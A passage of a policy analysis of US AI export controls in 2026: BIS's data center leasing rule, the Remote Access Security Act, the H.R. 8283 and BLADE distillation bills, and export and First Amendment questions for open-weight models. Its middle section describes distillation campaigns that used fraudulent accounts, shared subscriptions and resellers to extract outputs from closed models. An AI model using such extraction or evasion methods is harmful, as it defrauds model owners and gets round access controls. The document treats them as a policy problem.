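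The rule also tightened the checks that chip manufacturers make on designers in certain countries, and it formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

### One lease in Malaysia

Suppose a Chinese AI company has a subsidiary in Singapore. The subsidiary wants to lease 1,000 H100s from a Malaysian company's data center to train a commercial chatbot. Engineers in Singapore and Shenzhen will log in over the internet.

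Before 2025, the Malaysian company could buy the chips without a license because BIS did not require one for Malaysia. Leasing them to the subsidiary was a service under BIS's 2009 reasoning, so the lease did not need a license either. The May 2025 guidance would not have changed this because nobody involved knew of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose.

The subsidiary would have had more trouble buying the chips for itself. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that suppliers need a license to sell advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country, wherever the buyer is. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), BIS said the requirement had been in force since November 2023. But the AI Diffusion Rule had moved it to another part of the regulations, so when BIS stopped enforcing that rule, some companies wondered whether the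 requirement still applied. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reported that Trump administration officials disagreed about whether this had left a gap and whether companies had used it to ship Nvidia's newest chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

BIS calls section 744.24 a "logical extension" of the limit on sales to such subsidiaries. The section covers the lease in the example because the parent is Chinese and 1,000 H100s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million. Who needs the license depends on when the chips arrive and when the lease starts.

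If the Malaysian company orders new chips for the lease, a supplier that knows what they are for needs a license under section 744.24. The supplier would need a license to export the chips to Malaysia anyway.

If the chips are already in Malaysia and have been serving local hospitals, the Malaysian company needs a license before using them to serve the Chinese-owned subsidiary instead. The rule treats this change of use as licensable by BIS, even though the chips don't move. It applies to whoever has the chips, including a company that bought them secondhand and never dealt with the original exporter.

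If the lease began before the rule came out, the Malaysian company has until February 17, 2027 (90 days from November 19) to obtain a license. Without one, it must stop the service or "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date is not enough, and BIS's regulations generally allow up to 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the President. A provider that waits for the comment period to end on January 19 before applying would have only 29 days left.

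The table compares the lease, and some variations on it, with what BIS could do if the House version of the Remote Access Security Act became law. The table covers only cases where nobody knows of a military or weapons purpose.

| Arrangement | Before 2025 | Section 744.24 | Remote Access Security Act, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips sent to Malaysia for the lease | No license | Supplier needs a license if it knows about the lease | BIS could also require a license for the subsidiary's access |
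| Lease of chips already in Malaysia, starting now | No license | Data center needs a license for the change of use | BIS could require a license for access |
| Lease that began before the rule | No license | Data center must get a license within 90 days or risk future restrictions | BIS could require a license for continued access |
| Lease of only 700 H100s | No license | No license, if the site provides no other computing power to D:5 or Macau companies | BIS could require a license for access |
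| Lease of 1,000 H100s in Virginia | No license | Probably no license | BIS could require a license for access |

The last column shows what BIS could require by writing a rule under the Act.

### Leases that began before the rule

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS also makes "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of past data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. The firm advises companies to assess their enforcement risk and consider raising their concerns during the comment period.

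Under BIS's earlier opinions, ordinary rentals of this kind probably did not already need a license. Wiley's lawyers write that, before the new rule, export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to users in places where sending the chips would have required a license. They base this on the 2009 opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

The 90-day period also fits better with the lawyers' view. If a lease had been illegal all along, it would be odd for BIS to let it continue for three months while the provider sought permission.

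BIS would have a better case against some individual projects. The 2009 opinion would not protect a provider that knew its customer worked for Chinese military intelligence, or a supplier that sold chips to a Chinese-owned subsidiary without a license and called the deal a lease.

The penalty BIS threatens for missing the 90-day deadline is future restrictions on the data center, which could cut off its supply of new chips. That threat would worry a company that plans to expand, but much less so one that already has all the chips it needs. BIS may have chosen this penalty because continuing an existing lease involves no new export, reexport or change of use for which BIS could require a license.

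### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

The rule already does much of what supporters of the Remote Access Security Act wanted for AI chips overseas. BIS could extend the rule to smaller clusters without Congress, for example by lowering the threshold to 6,000,000 TPP. The Act's main advantage is that it would let BIS regulate access to a chip without first finding an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer.

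The Act would make the biggest difference for chips in the United States. Section 744.24 appears not to cover the Virginia data center, because nobody exports its chips or transfers them within a foreign country. A Chinese company could face a license requirement for renting 1,000 H100s in Malaysia but not for renting the same chips in Virginia. The US government can investigate a domestic data center more easily, which is some reason to treat it differently, but the Virginia cluster would be just as useful for training a model. Under the Act, BIS could require a license for both.

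The Act would also help BIS control access to chips already abroad. The Malaysian company could no longer argue that an old lease involved no new transfer, because BIS could require a license for each customer's continued access.

#### Controlling the user

Section 744.24 focuses on companies that send chips or change their use, and on what those companies know at the time. Suppose the Singapore subsidiary hides its Chinese parent, and the Malaysian company finds out four months into the lease, having not known about the forbidden end use when the lease began. BIS might argue that continuing the lease counts as a new transfer, but that is a strained way to describe letting the same customer keep using the same chips.

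Under the Act, BIS could write a rule that required a license for every login after the discovery. It could also act directly against the subsidiary for gaining access without a license and ban it from renting controlled chips elsewhere. BIS already has some power over dishonest customers, because the EAR prohibit making false statements in connection with an export and causing someone else to violate the rules. But the Act would make the user's unlicensed access itself a violation.

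#### Legal footing

BIS has a strong legal argument when a supplier sends new chips to a data center for a Chinese customer. The supplier is exporting an item, and BIS has imposed end-use controls on exports for decades.

The argument is weaker for chips that are already installed. BIS can point out that ECRA's definition of an in-country transfer includes a change in end use, and that serving Malaysian hospitals is a different use from training a Chinese company's AI model. The data center's operator could respond that it rented out computing power before and still does, so only the customer has changed, not the end use or the end user. It could cite BIS's opinion that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR.

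The company could also quote Senator Dave McCormick's statement that BIS lacks authority over training on remote chips, although a court would not have to accept a senator's description of existing law. Because ECRA makes it hard to sue BIS over the rule itself, the company would most likely make these arguments when defending itself against a penalty.

The Act would settle most of this dispute for future rentals by explicitly authorizing BIS to control remote access, but it would leave open whether BIS was right about past rentals.

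#### What the Act could miss

Section 744.24 would cover two cases that the House version of the Act would probably miss: a Chinese company leasing in Malaysia through a Delaware subsidiary, and Chinese engineers flying to Malaysia to work inside the data center. In both cases, the data center would provide computing power to a Chinese company or its subsidiary.

BIS would therefore have good reason to keep section 744.24 even if the Act passed. It could use its new authority for rentals in the United States and for old leases abroad.

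## The 2026 bills against copying closed models through their outputs

A company in Hangzhou that cannot get the weights of Claude or GPT can still send these models thousands of problems over the internet, keep the answers, and train its own model to give similar ones. The weights stay on the American developers' servers, so a control on weights, such as BIS's 2025 rule, does not apply.

Two bills introduced in 2026 would punish foreign companies that copy closed American models through their outputs without permission. Neither would require a license to use or sell an AI service. As of early December 2026, neither had become law.

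### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer uses a strong "teacher" model to train a weaker "student":

1. The developer collects questions on subjects where the student is weak, such as programming.
2. It sends the questions to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the teacher's code to see whether it works.
4. It trains the student on the rest, adjusting the student's weights until its answers resemble the teacher's.

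Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small project of this kind in November 2024, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. If the original answers averaged 1,000 tokens, they totaled 5 million tokens. A developer might train a large model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, 3 million times as many.

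The student model does not gain all of the teacher's abilities, and its developer still needs chips to train and run it. But a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to Chinese developers short of computing power because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query many times.

### The accusations against six Chinese companies

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation attacks on their models. Anthropic said Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. That averages about 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could easily reach that number, so Anthropic would have to link the accounts to one another to recognize a campaign.

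The White House made a similar accusation in an April 23 memo and promised to share information with companies and develop defenses (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026). In July, a White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026).

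On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a more detailed accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share, and used "transfer stations", resellers that pass on queries and help customers get around American companies' geographic restrictions.

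The advisory lists the models that several of the companies used and the skills they wanted to copy. Some of its details are doubtful. It dates DeepSeek's distillation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. It also says DeepSeek used these models to train R1 and V3, but both had come out by January 2025, so GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 could only have contributed to later versions.

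These mistakes do not refute the general accusation. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material, according to AsiaOne. But the paper is not evidence of fraudulent accounts or government involvement.

#### China's reply

Chinese officials have disputed the accusations. In talks in Chengdu in July, they told the US Commerce Department that distillation was a standard way to develop AI. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

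After the September advisory, China's Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, the state-run Global Times reported (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

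The American agencies also recognize distillation as a legitimate technique. Their complaint is about unauthorized access and scale.

#### How much distillation explains

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, has called theft through distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, according to Just Security.

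Query records can show that a company collected answers, but not how much those answers improved its model. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the American data. Distillation seems to have helped, probably a good deal in areas such as programming, but nobody has shown publicly that it was the main cause.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models' abilities might not hold up as methods of detecting and limiting distillation improved (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). The September advisory recommends that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. Customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers.

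### What the two bills would forbid

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with John Moolenaar on April 15, 2026. Senator Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, introduced S. 5252, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act (U.S. Senate, 2026), on August 5 with one other Republican and two Democrats.

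The bills use almost identical definitions. A "closed-source" model is one whose owner keeps the weights and other key technical information private, sets terms of use, and provides access through an interface it controls. The owner must be a US person, so the bills would not protect a closed model owned by a French company.

A "model extraction attack" means extracting such a model's capabilities without authorization to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. At least one of the following must also be true:

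- the user gets around technical, contractual or geographic limits on access;
- the user relies on fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials;
- the user breaks terms of service that specifically prohibit using the outputs to train or improve another model.

The government could infer the user's purpose from patterns such as the volume and timing of queries, coordination between accounts, or a focus on particular skills, even if a company denied that it was collecting training data. But a laboratory testing a model's safety might also send many queries on one subject from several accounts, so these patterns alone would be weak evidence.

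Both bills target foreign companies and individuals that carry out an attack, including anyone based in or controlled from China or Russia. They also cover attackers from any other foreign country, so the government could list a start-up in Paris, but not an American company that did the same thing.

#### Could the bills catch ordinary research?

OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions. The researchers in the Shanghai university project used OpenAI's outputs to improve Alibaba's model. If no exception applied, the project could qualify as a "model extraction attack", even with 5,000 answers and an honestly opened account.

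In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) objects that H.R. 8283 relies too heavily on terms of service, which are private contracts that vary between companies and change often. She would limit the offense to intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction. She also wants explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing.

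Both bills exclude training that complies with the model owner's terms or has the owner's permission, and both call authorized training a legitimate research method. They don't protect a researcher who breaks the terms for a harmless purpose. Maldonado's version would, but it could also let a large company escape punishment if it bought access under its own name and then ignored a ban on training.

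### How the government would respond

H.R. 8283 originally put the State Department in charge of identifying attackers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee gave that job to the Commerce Department at its April 22 markup and approved the bill 43 to 0, according to IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). In June, Huizenga proposed an amendment to add the revised text to the House's annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

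The main difference between the bills is that the House version leaves the penalties to the executive branch, whereas the Senate version requires them.

| | H.R. 8283, June text | BLADE Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who identifies attackers | Commerce, with other export control agencies, within 180 days of enactment | The same |
| Entity List | Agencies vote on whether to add a company | BIS must add every company identified |
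| Sanctions | President may block a company's property | President must block it |
| Waiver | No specific provision | President may waive either penalty after certifying that this is in the national interest |
| Public list of attackers | On Commerce's website for up to five years | On Commerce's website, with no stated time limit |

*Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2026) says the bill would "authorize" export controls and sanctions, but the bill would make them mandatory. Its broad definition therefore matters more. Under the House bill, the agencies could identify the Shanghai researchers as attackers and still decide not to penalize the university, whereas the BLADE Act would require the President to issue a waiver to spare it.

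The House bill also appears to have a drafting mistake. It requires a vote only on companies that Commerce identifies in routine checks after its first assessment. The assessment is due within 180 days of enactment and the vote within 210, so the required vote might cover only companies identified in the 30 days between. BIS could still list the others under its existing powers. The BLADE Act avoids the problem by covering companies identified in either the first assessment or later checks.

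Both bills also cover foreign resellers that knowingly help companies from countries of concern get around a model owner's location restrictions. The bills exempt services that do nothing more than disguise a user's location for the sake of free expression.

#### Evidence and information sharing

Maldonado expects the public list to rely on AI companies' own disclosures, which the government may not have independently verified. She wants Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each listing that keeps classified sources secret. The bills let AI companies keep the confidential information they provide out of the published list, so an accused company might struggle to find out why it was listed.

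Under both bills, Commerce would set up a confidential channel for AI companies to report attacks voluntarily. This would let Anthropic tell the government about a suspicious group of accounts, but it would not settle whether Anthropic could share the same information with OpenAI. The IAPS memo warned that antitrust and privacy law might discourage companies from cooperating.

A separate bill from July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would create a legal exemption for sharing information about AI security risks in good faith, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026). The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) said it would still prohibit price-fixing and other anticompetitive conduct unrelated to security. Another bipartisan proposal, from October, would have the federal government develop guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan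 bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

#### Progress by December

On August 5, the Senate referred the BLADE Act to its Banking Committee, whose chairman, Tim Scott, is a cosponsor. On November 15, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass the House bill. Neither bill is among the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to include in the combined defense bill.

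### What the penalties would do to a company that only sends queries

BIS put Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025, but the security agencies say the company had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

The Entity List covers items, not services. Under the reasoning of BIS's 2014 opinion, answering a listed company's queries does not export software, so an American developer would usually not need a BIS license to sell the company an account.

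The model's answer could be an exception. If a model writes a new program and sends it to a listed company in Beijing, software has left the United States. BIS usually requires a license to send a listed company anything subject to the EAR, including goods that most other buyers can receive without one. But BIS's 2009 opinion concluded that a cloud provider is not the exporter of data that its user takes out. Both opinions predate AI models that write software, so it is unclear how BIS would apply them.

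A listing could still hurt a distiller by restricting its other purchases, such as chips, servers and software it installs on its own machines. Alibaba, for example, could lose its permission to buy Nvidia's H200. The threat would be weaker for a company that already obtains chips illegally. IAPS cites reports that DeepSeek trained its V4 model in China on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200.

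#### Sanctions can reach services

Sanctions would affect access to models more directly. They would block the company's property in the United States or in the hands of US persons, and Treasury's rules for such sanctions generally prohibit providing services to the company. OpenAI could not knowingly sell a sanctioned company a subscription, even though a subscription is not an "item" under export control rules. American customers would also generally have to stop paying the company for its services.

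This would be a severe penalty for Alibaba, which does business around the world, but much milder for a small laboratory with few American customers or suppliers. A company under either penalty could still open more accounts under false names. The bills therefore depend on deterring companies with something to lose and on making resellers afraid to help them.

### Would any bill license access to AI services?

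Under H.R. 8283 and the BLADE Act, whether training on a closed model's answers counts as an attack depends partly on whether the model's owner allowed it. If Anthropic agreed to let Alibaba train a model on Claude's answers, neither bill would treat this as an attack or require a government license for it, even if the resulting model helped the Chinese military. If Anthropic later withdrew permission and Alibaba continued, the training could then count as an attack.

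The expired ENFORCE Act could have let BIS require licenses for access to the most dangerous models through its controls on US persons. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act might also let BIS require licenses for AI services, if asking a chatbot a question counts as "access", but BIS would first have to write a rule.

Such a rule would let the government block sales that a model's owner wanted to make. It would do less against the distillation described in the September advisory, because the companies doing it were already evading American developers' restrictions. Developers would have a stronger legal reason to check their customers, but they would still have to work out which of thousands of ordinary-looking accounts belonged to the same laboratory.

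## What the proposals mean for openly released models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the kind of file that BIS's 2025 control was meant to keep out of China. Anyone can download the weights, run them on their own chips and change them, and the developer usually doesn't know who has downloaded them. An export license normally names a recipient, so requiring one before weights go online would amount to a ban on open release unless BIS issued a general permission.

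As of early December 2026, no BIS rule requires a license to post model weights on a public website, because the EAR exclude published material. BIS wrote that exclusion and could change it.

### The exclusion for published material

Published information and software are not "subject to the EAR", so BIS's ordinary license requirements do not apply to them. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines material as published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting a file on a public website meets that definition.

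Suppose a nonprofit in Seattle trains a language model. If it emails the weights to a tester in Nairobi before release, it exports an unpublished item, but it probably needs no license because the Commerce Control List has no general entry for weights. After the nonprofit posts the weights publicly, people anywhere can download them without a BIS license. If an American company then fine-tunes the model and keeps the new weights private, the EAR apply to those weights.

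The dispute over whether weights are "technology" or "software" matters less for openly released models than for closed ones. If weights are neither, they are probably outside the EAR, published or not. A note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes information that does not meet the definition of technology.

The terms of a release can affect whether a model's weights count as "published" under section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations. Many open-weight licenses limit how a model may be used, for example by requiring large companies to negotiate a separate agreement, but may still let everyone pass on copies. A developer that approves each downloader and forbids sharing probably has not published the weights. A license that lets anyone download the weights but forbids passing them to people in certain countries is harder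 to classify, and section 734.7 has no provision on AI models that would settle the question.

#### How BIS could narrow the exclusion

BIS's rules on scope describe how far the agency has used its legal authority and expressly do not define the limits of that authority. BIS generally does not control published files, but it has already made two exceptions. It controls some encryption software unless the source code meets separate conditions. It also controls files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun or its frame, even if they are on a public website.

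The gun files are the closer precedent. Like weights, they are useful mainly because a machine can run them, and few people would read them to learn. BIS could add a similar exception for the weights of dangerous models without waiting for Congress, though it would face a First Amendment challenge.

BIS could also act against one developer before a release. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export two closed-weight models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. Customers regained access to Fable 5 by early August.

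Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the directive, suggests that Anthropic could have relied on section 734.7 because its software was widely available. That argument seems weak, since customers received the models' answers but never the weights. The essay's stronger argument is that answering a foreign user's question does not "release" the model. It cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

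An open developer would have more trouble with a letter like this. It is about to send a file of unpublished weights abroad, so BIS would not need to stretch the meaning of "export". The developer could reply that posting the file publishes it and so takes it outside the EAR at the moment of release. Section 734.7 does not address a developer that publishes a file after BIS has told it to get a license.

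### Published weights under the ENFORCE Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *ENFORCE Act* (2024), which expired in January 2025, would have let BIS restrict exports of published weights despite the exclusion. Section 4 would have allowed a license requirement for Americans who export covered AI systems, "including items that are not subject to control", a category that includes published weights.

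The bill's definition of a covered system also created more difficulty for open developers, because it included models that someone "could foreseeably" modify to become dangerous. The developer of a closed model can refuse to fine-tune it for a suspicious customer, but the Seattle nonprofit can't control who fine-tunes a model it has released. Publishing a fine-tuning guide, as open developers often do, would also make dangerous modifications easier to foresee.

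The bill's power over activities that "may support" a covered system could also have affected people who had never trained a model. For example, an American programmer who fixes a bug in free software for running models supports every model that runs on it, though BIS would probably have excluded such work.

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI uploaded the weights of Kimi K3 to Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models. If the ENFORCE Act had been law, Moonshot would not have needed a license, because it is not a US person. But BIS could have required Hugging Face to get one before sending K3 to a user in Brazil. The user could still have downloaded the same file from a Chinese site.

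#### The exemption for informational materials

The bill's last section amended the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the President restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. Most Treasury sanctions are based on it. Congress has limited the law with the Berman Amendment, which bars the President from using IEEPA to stop the import or export of "informational materials", such as books, films and recordings.

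The exemption does not cover some controlled exports. As quoted in the ENFORCE Act, it excludes exports controlled under section 5 of the Export Administration Act of 1979, on national security, and under section 6, on foreign policy, but the latter only where the controls promote nonproliferation or antiterrorism. Congress repealed both sections in 2018, when it passed ECRA. The bill would have replaced these references with section 1754 of ECRA, where it would also have added the license power for covered AI systems.

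The change was partly an overdue technical update, but it would also have widened the exception to IEEPA's exemption for informational material. Any export controlled under section 1754 would have lost the exemption, whatever the purpose of the control. If the President had used IEEPA to forbid Americans to send a covered model to a Chinese company, the developer could no longer have defended itself by arguing that the weights were informational material.

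The amendment would have changed less than it appears to, because the exemption limits only IEEPA, and BIS draws its authority over exports from ECRA. BIS could have required licenses for covered models with or without the amendment. The Treasury Department, which enforces sanctions under IEEPA, would have benefited most.

The exception also applies only to exports, so the amendment would not have helped a president who wanted to stop Americans from downloading Chinese models. If the government sanctioned Alibaba under IEEPA for distillation, an American company that downloaded Alibaba's next free model could argue that it was importing informational material. That argument would be strongest for a finished file that Alibaba had already released to everyone, because Treasury's sanctions rules exempt only material that already exists. Paying Alibaba to customize the model would be buying a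 service, which would be much harder to defend.

It is unsettled whether an AI model counts as informational material. In a lawsuit filed against the June directive on June 23, 2026, a company called Legion Legaltech argued that it does, according to the Harvard Law Review essay.

### What the other measures would change

Controls on remote access affect open developers through the chips they rent. Under the Remote Access Security Act, BIS could require a license before a French start-up rented a cluster in Virginia to train an open model. The act could also affect an American research group if volunteers in other countries logged in to its cluster to help with training. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home is using their own computer rather than a remote one, and the download itself transmits published material.

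Section 744.24, BIS's November 2026 data center rule, does not distinguish between open and closed developers. A Chinese company has the same trouble renting 1,000 H100s in Malaysia whether it plans to give its model away or sell access to it.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on published weights | Other effects on open developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENFORCE Act | Expired in January 2025 | BIS could have required a license from US persons | Licenses for work that supports covered models |
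| ECCN 4E091 | Removed on November 19, 2026; never enforced | None, because it excluded them | Could have covered large closed models built on open ones |
| Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) | Passed the House; not passed by the Senate | Probably none | BIS could require a license when foreign developers rent US chips |
| Section 744.24 | In force since November 19, 2026 | None | Fewer chips for Chinese developers |
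| H.R. 8283 and the BLADE Act | Introduced; neither enacted | No license requirement | Penalties for foreign developers that copy closed American models |

The distillation bills protect only closed models, so they would not penalize a company for training on the answers of a rival's open model. But they might penalize a European developer for training on Claude's answers in violation of Anthropic's terms, even if it released the resulting model openly.

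### Whether weights are speech

American developers also have a constitutional argument against any license requirement for publishing weights. The argument dates from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption as a military technology and required licenses to send it abroad, including by posting it online.

#### The encryption cases

The State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed a license to publish an encryption method and its source code. He sued in 1995. After the government moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department, he continued the case against that department's rules.

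In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It held that the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The First Amendment requires strict safeguards for such systems, but this one gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision, and lacked proper court review. The majority kept its holding narrow, neither treating all software as expressive nor taking a position on machine-readable object code.

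That ruling is no longer precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place, and the case went back to the trial court, which dismissed it in 2003.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. A trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that source code is mainly functional. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can.

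The Sixth Circuit sent the case back for the trial court to consider the new, looser rules, without striking down the licensing rules. It explained that the government may regulate what code does if the regulation serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than necessary. *Junger* is still precedent in the four states of the Sixth Circuit, but it leaves the government considerable freedom to regulate code.

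BIS's rules still reflect these disputes. A printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the EAR, but the same code on a disk can be.

#### From source code to weights

A programmer can learn how a method works by reading source code, but nobody can learn this by reading a model's weights, which can be a list of a trillion numbers. For this reason, Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights function mainly as instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), an analysis of how courts might treat AI licensing, likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

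There are two objections to this comparison. First, researchers study weights directly to find out how a model stores facts or why it refuses some requests, so the file can carry information between experts. Second, an essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of human expression and therefore have a clear claim to be speech themselves, which would subject restrictions to the strictest constitutional test.

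Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that it makes little sense to treat a chatbot's outputs as messages from any person, since its developer may disagree with them or never have thought of them. The essay accepts that some laws on weights could still be unconstitutional. For instance, a law that banned only models with certain political views would be hard to defend under almost any First Amendment theory.

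Rozenshtein's argument about the comparison with source code is stronger. The Ninth Circuit panel protected Bernstein's code because people read it, and declined to extend its reasoning even to object code, which weights resemble more closely. But courts have not settled the question. Even if they ruled for developers, BIS could still defend a narrow rule under *Junger* on models that tests had shown to be dangerous, though a rule covering every model above a certain size would be harder to defend.

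Procedure might cause BIS more difficulty than the definition of speech. If weights are speech, the ENFORCE Act had much the same defects that the panel found in the encryption rules: officials had wide discretion, the bill set no deadline for license decisions, and ECRA makes it hard to challenge BIS in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system while it remains unsettled whether weights are speech. Deadlines and prompt court review would be natural candidates, and would also help developers whose release dates depend on a license decision.

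### The argument over open release

In July 2024, another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, recommended against restricting the open models then available. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for later models. It proposed that the government monitor open-weight models for risks beyond those posed by closed models and existing technology.

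The recommendation came a week after Meta, an American company, released Llama 3.1, one of the strongest open models. Two years later, the market had changed and the debate was about Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Some Trump administration officials had suggested that they were about to restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

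On July 24, 2026, technology companies and open-source organizations responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, the research group EleutherAI, Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI signed it. It had more than 270 signatories by August 3.

#### Security

The signatories concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability that they can inspect and adapt. They add that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

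Anthropic did not sign. Three days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in a statement that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Amodei instead called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

The signatories' argument is strongest for cybersecurity. A defender who uses a model to find a flaw in a program can fix it, and the fix protects everyone who installs it. But if a hospital updates its software only once a year, an attacker may use the same model against it before it installs the fix. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because a laboratory cannot fix a weakness in the human immune system in a week. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing advanced open models, stresses that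 nobody can recall a model after release and that users can bypass its safeguards. A developer that discovers a dangerous biological ability after release therefore has no remedy.

Tech Policy Press's article accepts the signatories' case against a ban but rejects the idea that open models should be exempt from rules on reducing risk. Such rules could, for example, require developers to test a model before releasing it. Open release would remain legal for most models, and testing would catch some dangerous ones before they were released, which cannot be undone.

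#### Access and competition

Small organizations often depend on open models. The Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that uses them, told the Commerce Department in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that open models increase competition and have advantages over closed ones for organizations like its own. The comment also argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication of open models. Signatories of the 2026 letter make a similar economic argument, that a company can run a cheap open model for routine work and pay for the best closed model only when it needs one.

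An article in Just Security argues that export controls would end open access to models because developers would have to check who their users were, and that people inside the United States could misuse the models anyway. Michael McCaul replied to such objections in 2024 that BIS could choose not to control open models, and BIS did exempt them in its 2025 rule on weights. But the ENFORCE Act as introduced did not require BIS to exempt them.

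Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes some critics' claims that open weights do economic harm by discouraging investment in the most advanced models and by eventually leading the state to provide AI as public infrastructure. The first claim has some force, because a company that spends billions on training has to recover the money, and a free model of nearly the same quality makes that harder. But export controls on American releases would do little about this when the free model comes from China.

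### Chinese models in American companies

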